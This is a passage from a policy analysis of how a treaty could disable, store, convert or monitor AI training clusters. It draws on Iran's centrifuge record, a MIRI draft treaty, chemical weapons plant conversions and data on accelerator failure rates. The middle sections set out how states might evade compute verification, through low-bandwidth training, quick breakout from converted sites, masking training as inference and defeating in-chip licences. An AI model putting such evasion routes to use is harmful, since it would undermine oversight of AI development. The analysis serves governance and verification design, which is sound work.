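Training a model across disconnected racks would need little bandwidth. A rack has enough memory to train a model of roughly 800 billion parameters. Sending and receiving that model's changes in 8-bit form over a 10 Gbps connection takes about 21 minutes, which is less than the time INTELLECT-1's sites trained alone between exchanges. An ordinary business internet line for each rack might therefore be enough, although it is almost 3,000 times slower than the rack's normal links. Using separate eight-chip servers would be harder, because each could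 hold only about 40 billion parameters during training. Developers would have to split a larger model across several servers, which some companies have done, but only with small models.

Epoch AI doubts that projects that train models over the internet will catch up with the frontier this decade, mainly because they will struggle to gather enough chips. A party that has dismantled its network would not have this problem, because it already owns the chips. It could also lay its own fibre. In Epoch AI's hypothetical training run, connecting the 23 sites costs $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of the data centres, and makes training at most 5% slower. Moving servers to distant buildings would not prevent training unless inspectors also controlled the links between the buildings.

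Dismantling the network would therefore mainly make training slower and less efficient. A clause that relied on it would have to cap the traffic leaving each server or rack at a very low level, let inspectors measure that traffic continuously, and lower the cap as training methods improved. The cap would also have to leave room for permitted inference, which needs far less bandwidth than training because it mostly sends text.

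### Iran's stored centrifuges

Iran's centrifuges show what can happen to equipment that a state keeps in storage under international monitoring. A centrifuge spins uranium gas to raise the share of the isotope that reactors and bombs need. One machine raises that share very little, so engineers connect around 170 of them with pipes to form a cascade. Without the pipes, the machines are about as useful for enrichment as unconnected accelerators are for training a large model.

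Under the nuclear deal of July 2015, Iran agreed to cut its installed centrifuges from more than 19,000 to 6,104, all of the oldest type, the IR-1. Arms Control Association's *Iran Dismantling Centrifuges, IAEA Says* reports that 5,060 could keep enriching uranium at Natanz, while the other 1,044 would stay at Fordow, which Iran was to convert for other research. Iran worked quickly, removing 4,112 IR-1s from one hall in the first weeks at about 147 a day, according to World Nuclear News' *Iran removes centrifuges from enrichment plants*.

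The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) confirmed on 16 January 2016 that Iran had completed the required steps. The IAEA's *Verification and Monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2016) records that Iran had moved the surplus centrifuges from Natanz, with their pipework, into Hall B of the same plant, under continuous monitoring. These included two cascades of newer machines from the neighbouring pilot plant, one of 164 IR-2m centrifuges and one of 164 IR-4s. Iran went further with another cascade at the pilot plant, removing the rotors and electrical systems and injecting epoxy resin into the pipes.

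Analysts immediately saw the weakness in letting Iran store centrifuges. The Institute for Science and International Security, an American research group, estimated that Iran would need 7 to 13 months to produce enough weapon-grade uranium for a bomb. The lower figure applied if Iran reinstalled its stored IR-2m centrifuges.

The United States left the deal on 8 May 2018, and a year later Iran began to drop its own commitments. On 8 September 2019, Iran wrote to the IAEA that it would reinstall the piping for the two stored cascades. Inspectors found the preparations under way the same day, according to IAEA (2019). By 30 October, both cascades were accumulating enriched uranium, so the reversal took at most 52 days.

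According to FDD's *IAEA Iran Safeguards Report Analysis* (2019), Iran's enrichment capacity grew 36% over that reporting period, from 4,554 to 6,190 separative work units a year, the standard measure of enrichment. The two reinstalled cascades supplied 1,147 of the added units, or 70%. Some of the rest came from two cascades at Fordow that Iran had kept spinning without uranium throughout the deal and restarted on 9 November.

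Iran left most of the stored centrifuges in storage. It took IR-1s out mainly to replace broken ones, 118 of them over three reporting periods in 2019. In late 2021, it had only about 6,300 of an estimated 16,000 IR-1s installed, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *A Comprehensive Survey of Iran's Advanced Centrifuges* (2021). Its total enrichment capacity had not yet passed the pre-deal level. Iran was concentrating on newer centrifuges, and sabotage in 2020 and 2021 had damaged its centrifuge factories.

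By 21 April 2021, Iran had installed up to 1,044 IR-2m and 348 IR-4 centrifuges in the main plant at Natanz, as Murphy (2021) reported for Reuters. The institute calls the return of the IR-2m a "build-back" and the growth of the IR-4 and IR-6 a "build-up". Much of the build-back probably came from stored IR-2m machines, but Iran had to manufacture most of the centrifuges it added later.

| Date | What Iran had installed or restarted | Where the machines came from |
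|---|---|---|
| October 2019 | 164 IR-2m and 164 IR-4 | Storage |
| November 2019 | About 340 IR-1 at Fordow | Left in place during the deal |
| April 2021 | Up to 1,044 IR-2m and 348 IR-4 in the main plant | Probably both storage and new production |
| May 2025 | 39 cascades of IR-2m and 23 of IR-4 in the main plant | Mostly new production |

The last row comes to about 6,800 IR-2m and 4,000 IR-4 centrifuges, at up to 174 machines per cascade. Iran International cites the institute's estimate that Iran had close to 22,000 centrifuges of all types just before the Israeli and American attacks of June 2025, which is more than it had before the deal. Iran had returned two cascades from storage in less than two months, but it took over five years to build a larger and more modern fleet.

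Iran had stopped the monitoring of the storage long before that, in February 2021, and in June 2022 it removed the IAEA's remaining surveillance equipment installed under the deal. The IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) states that the agency has lost track of how many centrifuges Iran made and held, and cannot restore that knowledge.

The epoxied cascade took longer to restore. In February 2021, more than a year after the stored cascades had returned to use, the IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* reported that Iran had fitted new pipework in the first line of the pilot plant and had begun installing centrifuges. Iran may simply have had less use for that line, however. The 2025 attacks offer another comparison. The Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program* cites March 2026 testimony by the US Director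 of National Intelligence that Iran had not resumed enrichment, nine months after the attacks. But the bombing also wrecked the buildings, and the threat of further attacks may have deterred Iran from rebuilding.

### A sealed store for accelerators

In 2021, as governments discussed a return to the nuclear deal, the Institute for Science and International Security estimated that Iran could produce enough material for a bomb in five to six months if it only stored its advanced centrifuges. Keeping the time at 12 months would require further measures, such as destroying them. Negotiators would face a similar choice between storing the model site's accelerators and taking further measures, such as destroying them.

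The accelerators would be easy to store. The site's 12,500 servers weigh about 130 kilograms each, or 1,600 tonnes in total, and would fill 80 lorries carrying 20 tonnes each. Inspectors would check each chip against the register, seal the racks or crates, and watch the building with cameras that send footage directly to them. If the owner broke a seal, the other parties would know within hours.

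Early warning would not be enough by itself, since Iran had its stored cascades enriching uranium again within 52 days of its letter, even though inspectors watched the work. An owner that kept its sealed chips next to the empty racks could be faster still. It could start reinstalling them whenever its government gave the order, just as a submarine crew could start unbolting its Trident tubes.

Storing the chips in another country would change this. The owner would first need the host's consent or have to seize the chips by force. The host would have to be a state that neither side could easily pressure, and owners would want compensation while their chips aged and fell behind newer models. If no such host were available, the parties could shred the network and the switches inside the racks and store only the accelerators. This would add at most about five months to the delay from storage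 alone, and much less if the owner could get spare network parts.

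## Converting clusters to declared uses

Accelerators in storage earn their owner no money. A conversion clause would instead let the owner keep running them, but only for work that it had declared and that inspectors could check. The owner might use the chips to run an existing chatbot for customers, forecast the weather or simulate molecules, but not to train a large new model.

This kind of conversion changes what the owner may do with its hardware but not the hardware itself, so it is open to the same complaint that Russia made about the converted B-52H bombers under New START.

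### Declared sites and training limits in the MIRI draft

Scher and colleagues offer the fullest plan for conversion. Their draft applies to every "covered chip cluster", meaning any set of chips with more computing capacity than 16 H100s or more than 1,280 gigabytes of memory, which is what 16 H100s have combined. Chips belong to one set if they are in the same place, exchange data at more than 25 Gbps, or work together on a job. One NVL72 rack is over the limit, and so are three eight-chip H100 servers in the same building.

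Each party would have 120 days to bring these clusters into declared sites. Large data centres could stay where they are, under private ownership. Owners of small clusters might have to move them into a larger data centre and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do. If a party spread its chips over too many sites for inspectors to watch, the agreement's technical body could order it to use fewer sites.

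The draft then limits training by the number of operations a run uses.

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² operations | No approval or monitoring |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | Advance report, approval and monitoring |
| Above 10²⁴ | Banned |
| Further training of a model that predates the agreement, above 10²³ | Banned |

For a training run in the monitored range, the developer would hand over its code, its training data and an estimate of the run's size. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing. The developer could use only techniques on an approved list. If the model began to show worrying abilities, the technical body could halt training.

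The technical body could also exempt uses it considers safe, such as self-driving cars and medical technology, even from the 10²⁴ limit. An exempt site would keep the network, software and staff needed for very large runs, so it would be one of the easiest places to start a forbidden run.

Running an existing model of any size would remain legal. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ operations, and anyone can download many of them. Scher and colleagues see no way to stop people from using these models, so they would ban only large changes to them. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) sets the same limit of 10²⁴ operations but also bans possessing or using models above it. Under that draft, a converted data centre could not run even DeepSeek-R1. This would make conversion much less attractive to owners, but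 a state that broke the agreement would have weaker models to start from.

### From permitted work to a banned training run

Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s, working at half their peak speed, would take two years to perform 10²⁴ operations. The model site has 100,000 H100-equivalents, or 6,250 times as many, so at the same fraction of peak speed it would perform them in about 2.8 hours (17,520 hours divided by 6,250).

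| Training run | Operations | Time on 16 H100s | Time at the model site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the monitored range | 10²² | 7.3 days | 1.7 minutes |
| Limit for retraining older models | 10²³ | 73 days | 17 minutes |
| Limit for new models | 10²⁴ | 2 years | 2.8 hours |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4 × 10²⁴ | 8 years | 11 hours |
| OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B | 5 × 10²⁴ | 10 years | 14 hours |
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 1,000 years | 58 days |

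The 16-chip threshold makes a banned run impractical for anyone outside the declared sites, but it does not slow the owner of a declared site, who already has everything needed. The owner would stop the permitted job, load the training software and start the banned run. Reversal would therefore take hours and cost little more than the income lost from the permitted work.

Training a model as large as Grok 4 at the model site would take long enough for the other parties to have some time to respond. If they noticed on the first day, they would have 57 days left. A newer model that needed ten times as much computing would take 19 months to train there. The other parties would have far less time if the site were larger. Colossus 2 could repeat the Grok 4 run in about five days.

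### Chips that can only run models

A conversion would last longer if the hardware could not train at all. But most chips that run AI models can also train them, as MIRI's *Summary* (2026) points out, so other states would have to verify any claim that a cluster does only inference.

Chip designers could, in principle, make inference-only chips by leaving out the additional features that training needs. According to *Hardware Acceleration for Neural Networks* (2025), training needs extra kinds of operation, more memory, more precise arithmetic and better links to other chips. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, rated inference-only chips as moderately feasible and thought they would take one to four years to develop. They also warned that owners might be able to convert some of them back to training.

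That risk is smallest if the chip can run only one model. *The Immutable Tensor Architecture* (2025) proposes building a model's parameters into the chip's circuits, where they could never be changed. Existing inference chips load parameters from memory and can run any suitable program. The proposed chip would use an old manufacturing process and is projected to cost $52 to $165 per unit in batches of 10,000. These figures are for a design, and a large model would presumably need many such chips.

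Few companies would want to buy a chip that cannot run next year's model. But if an agreement allowed only existing large models, there would be no new large models to run, and the chip would lose much less of its value.

*Mutable Inference* (2026) describes an accelerator that trains a model during idle moments while serving it. If chips like this became common, inspectors could no longer treat training and inference as separate jobs.

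Nobody can turn an H100 into an inference-only chip, so the owner of the model site would have to shred its 100,000 H100s and install replacements. This form of conversion amounts to destroying the chips and compensating the owner with permitted hardware. The conversion would also have to wait until someone made the replacements.

### Licences and limits inside the chip

Another approach is to build enforcement of the rules into each accelerator. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reviews 20 ways of governing AI hardware and finds that those most useful for checking a treaty are the least developed. Built-in off-switches and meters that count a chip's operations both still need research. The paper cites one estimate that development would take 18 months to four years, and that it would then take another four years before enough chips had the new features.

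The most detailed design for an off-switch spreads thousands of small security circuits across the chip. Each circuit controls an essential function and stops its part of the chip unless it periodically receives a new cryptographic licence. Ten thousand such circuits would take up less than 1% of an H100.

A milder version would slow the chip to 1% of its normal speed. The model site would then have the computing power of 1,000 H100s and could still pass the 10²⁴-operation limit in twelve days.

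Expiring licences suit an agreement that might collapse, because the chips stop working unless someone renews them, whereas chips with a remote off-switch keep running until someone uses it. The MIRI draft would allow its Executive Council to disable chips remotely, but the council would at first consist of the United States and China and act only by consensus, so either country could block an order to disable its own chips. If both governments had to renew every licence, either could shut down the other's chips by not renewing. Many states would refuse to depend on a rival in this way, and Ansari regards this as the main objection to remote disablement.

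The technical difficulty is that the state trying to defeat the licence would have the chips in its own laboratories. Scher (2025), in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, calls this a major security problem for governance features on current chips. Ansari argues that the hardware need not be tamper-proof as long as tampering leaves visible traces, which is how the IAEA uses seals. That standard would work only until the inspectors left, because nobody could then check for the traces.

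Parties might be able to retrofit older chips instead of waiting for a new generation. Scher and Thiergart thought engineers could design and test a secure add-on processor in under two years and fit it to existing accelerators. In their later draft, Scher and colleagues expected retrofitting to take one to two years if the parties were already tracking the chips, but they knew of no significant progress towards such devices.

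Scher and Thiergart describe a simpler limit: dividing the chips into groups of 128, with fast links inside each group and very slow links to the outside. They think this would need only minor changes to existing equipment and no access to the owner's code. But a single group of 128 H100s could still perform 10²⁴ operations in three months.

Ansari mentions an American proposal to limit traffic leaving a group to 1 gigabyte per second, which is 8 Gbps. The low-communication training methods described earlier might need only about 10 Gbps for a whole rack, so this cap would hardly hinder them. He found no published analysis of what cap would stop frontier training while still permitting ordinary scientific computing.

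### Watching the work

Until such chips exist, conversion depends on continuous monitoring. The MIRI draft lists inspectors, cameras, measurements of power and network traffic, and repeat runs of declared jobs. Physical inspection is the only verification method that Ansari rates as ready to use, although it takes a lot of staff.

Scher and Thiergart describe a scheme in which the owner records what every accelerator did, and inspectors check a sample of jobs by rerunning parts of them on computers that both sides trust. The owner must then show that the hours it cannot account for are too few for a forbidden run.

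The smaller the forbidden run, the more complete the records have to be. A run at the limit of 10²⁴ operations takes about 280,000 chip-hours (16 chips for two years), and the model site has 876 million chip-hours in a year. To rule out one such run, the site's owner would have to account for more than 99.96% of those hours, and faults and idle time could easily exceed the remainder. To rule out another Grok 4, the owner would have to account for only about 84%. Records could therefore give good evidence against a frontier-scale run but almost none against a run just above the legal limit.

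Power measurements are getting better at detecting training. Training usually makes thousands of chips work and pause together, which produces a regular pattern in the power they draw. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) reports that a meter outside the chips can detect this kind of training even when the owner hides it among declared inference. An owner can weaken the method by varying the amount of work in each step, but over a long run the test still catches most disguised training within a day. That is early enough to interrupt a 58-day run, but a three-hour run would already be over.

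*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) uses sensors closer to the processor, but its measurements come from an Nvidia H200 in a test installation. Ansari notes that inspectors cannot distinguish training from work such as climate simulation by power alone, so readings are also harder to interpret at a site that does scientific computing. Inspection would be easier if each site had a single declared use.

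Inspectors could also monitor the data moving within a cluster or in and out of it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes tapping the links of individual chips, which carry terabytes per second, as very difficult. Taps between servers would be easier to install but would reveal less. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device on the connection between the cluster and the outside world. The device would record evidence of all data going in or out, and inspectors could later compare this evidence with the owner's declarations.

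A further check would confirm which model a site is running. Some processors have a sealed area that can sign a statement about the software inside it. *Beyond Training* (2026) finds only partial support for this from one vendor, and none in the public documentation of Anthropic or OpenAI. It suggests that companies could comply with a requirement to provide these statements within two or three years.

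| Measure | State of development in 2025–26 | If the host state expels the inspectors |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors and cameras | Ready | Ends at once |
| Power and current meters | Working in tests | The owner can disconnect them |
| Slow links between groups of chips | Possible with modified equipment | The owner can fit faster links |
| Signed statements about the running model | Partial, from one vendor | The owner can stop sending them |
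| Expiring licences | No working prototype | Chips stop, unless the state defeats the protection |
| Chips with fixed weights | Proposed design | Chips still cannot train |

The methods inspectors could use soonest all stop working when the inspectors leave. Only licences and fixed chips would keep a cluster converted after that, and neither is on sale yet.

### Converted chemical weapons plants

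The Chemical Weapons Convention, which came into force in 1997, is the closest precedent. It gave its original parties ten years to destroy their chemical weapons plants. A government could ask to convert a plant to peaceful use instead, but only "in exceptional cases of compelling need", and the conference of all parties had to approve the request. The convention and its annex on verification set strict conditions for conversion.

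- The owner had to destroy the specialised equipment and remove any features that set the building apart from an ordinary chemical factory.
- The converted plant had to be no easier to turn back into a weapons plant than any other civilian factory of a comparable kind.
- The original parties had six years to complete their conversions.
- Inspectors kept access for ten years after the conversion, and the convention's executive council then decided what further checks the plant needed.

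The parties later relaxed the deadline for states that joined late, so that Libya could turn its plant at Rabta into a medicines factory. States declared 97 plants in total, and Scher and colleagues note that most have been verifiably destroyed. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which oversees the convention, puts the final figures at 74 destroyed and 23 converted. No government is publicly known to have returned a converted plant to weapons production.

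The second condition would be a good rule for an AI agreement, but a cluster of H100s could not meet it. An ordinary data centre would need thousands of accelerators and a fast network before it could train a frontier model, and a converted site already has both. To satisfy the chemical weapons rule, its owner would have to destroy the accelerators and the interconnect, keeping only the building and general-purpose computers. The MIRI draft is much closer to letting a government keep its nerve gas reactors as long as it uses them to make pesticide.

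The convention also lets one party demand a short-notice inspection of another. Governments have not used this right against violators with a powerful patron, according to a proposal from Uppsala University (2026) for an AI inspection body modelled on the OPCW. Under the proposal, unusual computing activity would trigger an inspection automatically, without a government's accusation. The MIRI draft needs something similar because its Executive Council must approve such inspections by consensus, so either of the two countries with the most accelerators could block one.

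### Keeping or destroying the chips

Scher and colleagues considered destroying the world's accelerators and decided against it. Keeping them would let people go on using existing AI services, and the right to own and run chips under supervision would give governments a reason to join an agreement. The researchers also believe inspectors can track chips and check their use, so they do not think the longer breakout time is clearly worth destroying every accelerator.

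They acknowledge the objection that "the existence of AI chips makes breakout time too short". With existing chips, a country that decided to ignore the agreement might build superintelligence before anyone could stop it, whereas rebuilding from nothing might take a decade or more. They answer that good verification and the political will to enforce the agreement should be enough. They describe their choice as an attempt to balance costs and benefits, and admit they may have balanced them badly.

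Other published plans mostly keep the chips too. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements. Seven would use on-site inspectors and four would use kill switches, but the comparison has no category for destroying declared accelerators. Miotti's draft would have states report their hardware and let others verify it, without requiring them to destroy any. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) argues for an "Off Switch", the technical, legal and institutional means to shut down dangerous AI projects if necessary.

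Koopmanschap and Barten expect shutdown to work as a last resort, because the operator of a monitored site can cut the power to all its chips from one place. This is reassuring if a company breaks the rules and its government wants to stop it, but much less so if the government itself has decided to leave the agreement, since the operator would then answer to the state that wants the chips running.

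The breakout inequality, *T* < *D* + *R*, shows how many chips a party could safely keep. An H100 at half its peak speed performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second. If a forbidden run takes *C* operations and the other parties need *D* + *R* seconds to notice and respond, the run will not finish in time as long as the number of chips is below

*C* / (10¹⁵ × (*D* + *R*)).

| Time to notice and respond | Most chips a party could keep if the danger is another Grok 4 | If the danger is another DeepSeek-R1 |
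|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 830,000 | 6,600 |
| 2 months | 95,000 | 760 |
| 6 months | 32,000 | 250 |

If the others needed two months, the United States could keep only 95,000, or 0.2%, of the roughly 40 million H100-equivalents it will have at the end of 2026. That assumes it could use all 95,000 efficiently on one job. Even if dividing the work among many sites wasted five-sixths of the computing power, the limit would be 570,000, or 1.4%.

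These figures support destroying the chips, but how strongly depends on how dangerous the first forbidden model would be. A state that matched a 2025 model would not yet have superintelligence. To get there, it would probably need many experiments and several larger runs, each of which would give the other parties more time. Better algorithms would shorten that time by reducing *C*.

Supporters of keeping chips can also try to shorten the time governments take to respond. Miotti would require governments to prepare plans for halting dangerous training and to rehearse them regularly. Gathering chips into declared sites also helps, because a government that knows where all the chips are can disable them more easily. If Anyone Builds It says in its notes on the earlier draft that this would also make the chips easier to destroy if a party persisted in breaking the treaty. On this view, the parties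 can keep the chips now because they could still destroy them later, although that might mean attacking a data centre in a nuclear-armed country.

The two sides also differ over what an agreement is for. If each government mainly fears falling behind the others, keeping chips is fairly safe, because every party could restart within hours and the first to leave would gain only a small lead. If governments fear that anyone at all will build superintelligence, the others' ability to restart makes matters worse, because one departure could set off a race among all of them. Scher and colleagues hold the second view, so their decision to keep the chips is harder to defend than it would be for a government worried mainly about its rivals.

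Their case also assumes that existing models are safe to run. Scher and colleagues judged in August 2025 that the models of the time did not obviously seem capable enough to speed up the creation of superintelligence by inference alone. Scher said in a talk that month that the line would have to move if developers had already trained dangerous models. Negotiators would have to reassess this for the models available when they signed. If a model could do useful AI research, a converted cluster running thousands of copies of it would help its owner towards the capability the agreement was meant to prevent, even though the work was declared and permitted.

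## How kept chips wear out and fall behind

A party that stores its accelerators or converts them to permitted work still owns them. The evidence suggests that chips fail much too slowly to wear out within a few years, probably at a few per cent a year. If they did wear out that quickly, the other parties would only have to keep the agreement in force until then for a reversible step to become permanent.

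Estimates of how long an accelerator lasts vary widely, partly because people mean different things by its life. Its physical life ends when it breaks beyond repair. Its accounting life is the period over which its owner spreads the purchase price in the accounts. Its frontier life ends when the developers of the largest models move to newer chips. Only physical failure removes computing capacity, and companies publish the least about it.

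### The 9% estimate

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) covers 54 days in which Meta used 16,384 H100s in a single job to train Llama 3, a large language model. The job stopped unexpectedly 419 times. Meta attributed 148 of these interruptions to faulty GPUs and another 72 to the GPUs' high-bandwidth memory.

Shilov, in *Datacenter GPU service life can be surprisingly short*, used these counts to estimate that about 9% of the chips would fail each year. The 220 interruptions equal 1.34% of the 16,384 chips, and a year is 6.8 times as long as the 54-day period, which gives 9.1%. He then put the loss over three years at about 27%, three times the yearly rate. But a chip that fails in the first year cannot fail again in the second, so the losses should compound. At 9% a year, the loss after three years is 1 − 0.91³, or 25%. The gap grows with time, and after ten years adding the yearly rates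 gives a loss of 90%, while compounding gives 61%.

More seriously, a job can be interrupted without any chip failing permanently. When one accelerator reports an error, the whole job stops and restarts from its last saved state, and the accelerator may be working again within minutes. Over the 54 days, only three interruptions needed significant work from Meta's engineers, and software handled the rest. One bad machine can also stop a job repeatedly. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes a later Meta job on about 32,000 GPUs in which only seven servers caused 37 interruptions through corrupted calculations.

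That job had 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers a day, 30% of them from faulty GPU computation or high-bandwidth memory. If each server held eight GPUs, Shilov's method would give an annual GPU failure rate of about 3% instead of 9%. Meta had fixed some faults and become faster at isolating failing GPUs, so the lower rate may reflect better management more than longer-lasting chips.

Neither figure measures how many chips died. Both jobs were also too short to show what happens to a chip in its fifth year.

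### Longer records from Meta and Oak Ridge

*Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (Kokolis, Kuchnik and colleagues, 2024) covers 11 months of failures in two Meta clusters with 24,000 A100s. One cluster had 6.50 failures per 1,000 server-days and the other had 2.34. If every failure had destroyed a GPU, the first cluster would have lost 30% of its GPUs in a year, but the real loss was lower because many failures came from network links, file systems or software, including a driver bug that Meta later fixed. Meta replaced GPUs about three times as often in the first cluster as in the second, possibly because the first cluster's jobs were more demanding. The paper doesn't give the number of GPUs replaced.

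*ReviveMoE* (2026) cites higher hardware failure rates, of 2–5% a month, in IBM's AI clusters, with many faults requiring repair by the vendor. The figure covers all hardware, so it overstates the loss of accelerators. The need for vendor repairs also suggests that an owner without access to vendors would lose machines that it would normally get back.

The best evidence on how long chips physically last comes from Titan, a supercomputer with 18,688 Nvidia GPUs that Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee ran from 2012 to 2019. *GPU Lifetimes on Titan Supercomputer* (Ostrouchov, Maxwell and colleagues, 2020) analysed more than 100,000 GPU-years of its operation.

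*A Spatially Correlated Competing Risks Time-to-Event Model for Supercomputer GPU Failure Data* (Min, Hong and colleagues, 2023) analyses the first major failures among the 19,319 GPUs that the laboratory installed before 2016. In 3,093 cases, the GPU had a memory error that it could detect but not correct, and in 1,127 cases, the server lost contact with the GPU. Both kinds of failure often led the laboratory to replace the GPU. Together they affected 22% of the GPUs, although some of the others might have failed later if the laboratory had not replaced them first.

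Dividing these 4,220 failures by 100,000 GPU-years gives a failure rate of about 4% a year. The true rate for the older GPUs was probably a little higher, because the 100,000 GPU-years include time on newer GPUs, which rarely failed.

*GPU Age-Aware Scheduling to Improve the Reliability of Leadership Jobs on Titan*, by Zimmer, Maxwell and colleagues, reports that Titan at first had about one GPU failure a week, equivalent to 0.3% of its GPUs a year. When the failures peaked, after three and a half years of service, it was losing 12 computing units a day, or 23% a year. The laboratory, Nvidia and the manufacturer Cray traced the problem to a defect on the card that carried the chip, and the chip itself was sound. Titan therefore shows that a defect in a minor part can disable thousands of processors at about the same time, but not that processors themselves wear out after three or four years.

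Heat greatly affected how long the GPUs lasted. Titan's cabinets held three stacked cages of GPUs, and cold air entered from below. Goedecke, in *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years*, reads the laboratory's survival curves as showing that more than 95% of GPUs in the bottom cage lasted three years. After six years, survival in that cage ranged from just over 60% in the highest positions to more than 90% in the lowest. *SSH-Net* (2026), a new analysis of the same data, also finds that GPUs in the top cage survived less well than those in the bottom one. An owner that expected no replacements could therefore make its chips last longer by cooling them better.

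The H100 may be less reliable than Titan's much older GPUs. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) cites a finding that memory errors occur 3.2 times as often on an H100 as on an A100. These errors do not necessarily make a chip unusable, but they are a reason not to assume that newer accelerators will last as long as Titan's.

### The claim of one to three years

Shilov's article also reports a much shorter estimate from an unnamed person, described as a principal AI architect at Alphabet, who said that a heavily used data-centre GPU would last one or two years, or three at most. Shilov could not verify the person's identity. Goedecke traced the quotation to an anonymous investor's social media post and thinks it came from a service that pays industry insiders for interviews. A paid interviewee has an incentive to sound certain, and the person did not give a measured failure rate.

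Operators' statements suggest that chips last longer. Goedecke reports that Google says it has eight-year-old TPUs running at full utilisation. In February 2026, the head of Amazon's cloud business said that it had never retired a server with A100s, which Nvidia began making in 2020. Both companies benefit from making their hardware sound durable, and Amazon may have replaced individual GPUs inside its servers. Even so, an anonymous estimate is weak evidence against these statements and Titan's records, so a treaty should not assume that accelerators will last only three years.

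### Depreciation and frontier use

Large cloud companies depreciate their AI hardware over about five or six years (Tully, 2026, *The hidden menace behind Big Tech's AI arms race*). If the owner of the model site spread the $3.1 billion cost of its chips over six years, it would record about $520 million in depreciation a year. After six years, the chips would be worth nothing in its accounts but could still do as much arithmetic as before.

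Chris Brightman of the investment firm Research Affiliates argues that the economic life of AI hardware is about three years, not five or six. He calculates that an H100 earns a profit of $36,000 in its second year but loses more than $4,400 in its fourth. The chip still works, but newer chips do more with the same electricity. The H100's steady price casts some doubt on such a rapid decline.

His argument also depends on owners being able to buy newer chips. If an agreement stopped production, an H100 would have no better successor to compete with, and its owner could profit from it for much longer.

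The same is true of how long chips are used to train frontier models. Epoch AI measured the time from a chip's release to the publication of the last frontier model trained on it, counting a model as frontier if it was among the ten largest by training computation when it came out. For the V100 and later designs, the median was 3.9 years, with a range of 2.3 to 4.5 years. Only five designs met the criteria, because Epoch AI excluded any that had trained a frontier model in the previous seven months. That may have removed some of the chips with the longest use.

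Nvidia released the H100 in 2022, so if it follows the median, it would be leaving frontier training about now. That would not mean it could no longer train a dangerous model, since a cluster of H100s that trained Grok 4 could train it again.

### The model site after five and ten years

If a fraction *r* of the chips fails each year and nobody replaces them, the number left at the model site after *t* years is

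100,000 × (1 − *r*)^*t*.

The table's low rate, 2%, is close to the rate for the best-cooled GPUs on Titan. The middle rate, 4%, is Titan's overall average, and the high rate, 9%, comes from counting every GPU interruption in the Llama 3 job as a dead chip.

| Yearly failure rate | Chips left after 5 years | Chips left after 10 years | Time to train another Grok 4 after 10 years | Time until half the chips have failed |
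|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 90,400 | 81,700 | 71 days | 34 years |
| 4% | 81,500 | 66,500 | 87 days | 17 years |
| 9% | 62,400 | 38,900 | 149 days | 7 years |

Even at the high rate, a ten-year-old site could exceed the draft treaty's limit of 10²⁴ operations in about seven hours. The site would take 49 years to wear down to 1,000 chips at the high rate and 113 years at the middle one, and those 1,000 chips could still exceed the limit.

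A constant failure rate is a simplification, and Titan shows that it can be badly wrong. Suppose the model site lost 4% of its chips a year for three and a half years, and then 23% a year, Titan's peak rate, for the rest of the decade. About 15,000 chips would remain, and they could train another Grok 4 in just over a year. A defect like Titan's would delay a return to frontier training far more than ordinary wear would, but the parties could not count on such a defect, and it might affect only one side's chips.

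The estimate also assumes that the owner can use every surviving chip. After five years at the middle rate, only about 20% of the eight-chip servers would still have all eight working (0.815⁸). But technicians could move working chips from damaged servers to fill others, which would give the owner about 10,200 full servers instead of 2,400. A clause that banned new parts would therefore have much less effect if it let owners move old ones between servers.

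Better algorithms would also more than make up for the chips that wear out. Even at the slowest rate of progress in Epoch AI's range, less than a month of algorithmic improvement would offset a year of chip losses at the middle rate of loss.

### Chips in storage

The failure rates from Meta and Titan apply only to running chips, so a treaty should not use them for chips in storage. Titan's failures depended on heat as well as age, and a chip in sealed storage produces no heat, so it should last longer than one in use. But damp can still corrode metal contacts, and rough handling can damage boards or connectors.

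The other parties would be safest assuming that stored chips do not age, so that all 100,000 would still work after ten years. Inspectors could check this by running a random sample of 1,000 each year. If 4% of the stored chips had failed, between 3% and 5% of the sample would usually have failed. The owner might object to breaking the seals, but the inspectors could replace them after each test.

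Storage would also favour a party that used its chips less. If one side ran its accelerators for ten years at the middle failure rate while the other stored an equal number in good condition, the second would finish with 50% more working chips than the first. Stored chips can also serve as spares. An owner that ran 50,000 chips and stored another 50,000 could replace the 2,000 that failed each year for 25 years. An agreement would therefore have to forbid such transfers or deduct them from the owner's allowance.

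### New production and spare parts

If factories keep making accelerators, kept chips fall behind newer ones long before they fail. Since mid-2024, the model site would have gone from one of the world's largest to less than a tenth the size of Colossus 2, but at the middle failure rate it would have lost only about 9% of its chips. A party that stored 100,000 H100s while others kept building would soon have little chance of catching up, although it could still train the models of 2025.

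If production stopped everywhere, each party's stock of chips would shrink slowly but would not become outdated. The H100 would remain close to the best chip available because nobody could make a better one. Wear would reduce every side's capacity by similar amounts, with some variation due to cooling, use and hidden spares.

Replacement parts would stop even this slow decline. Nvidia had stopped making Titan's GPUs by the time they began to fail, and Oak Ridge at first expected to replace only some of them. But by July 2017 it had replaced 9,500, about half the machine's total, with GPUs that suppliers had found or newly made, and failures then fell. An agreement would therefore have to include spare accelerators in its register, even those long out of production.

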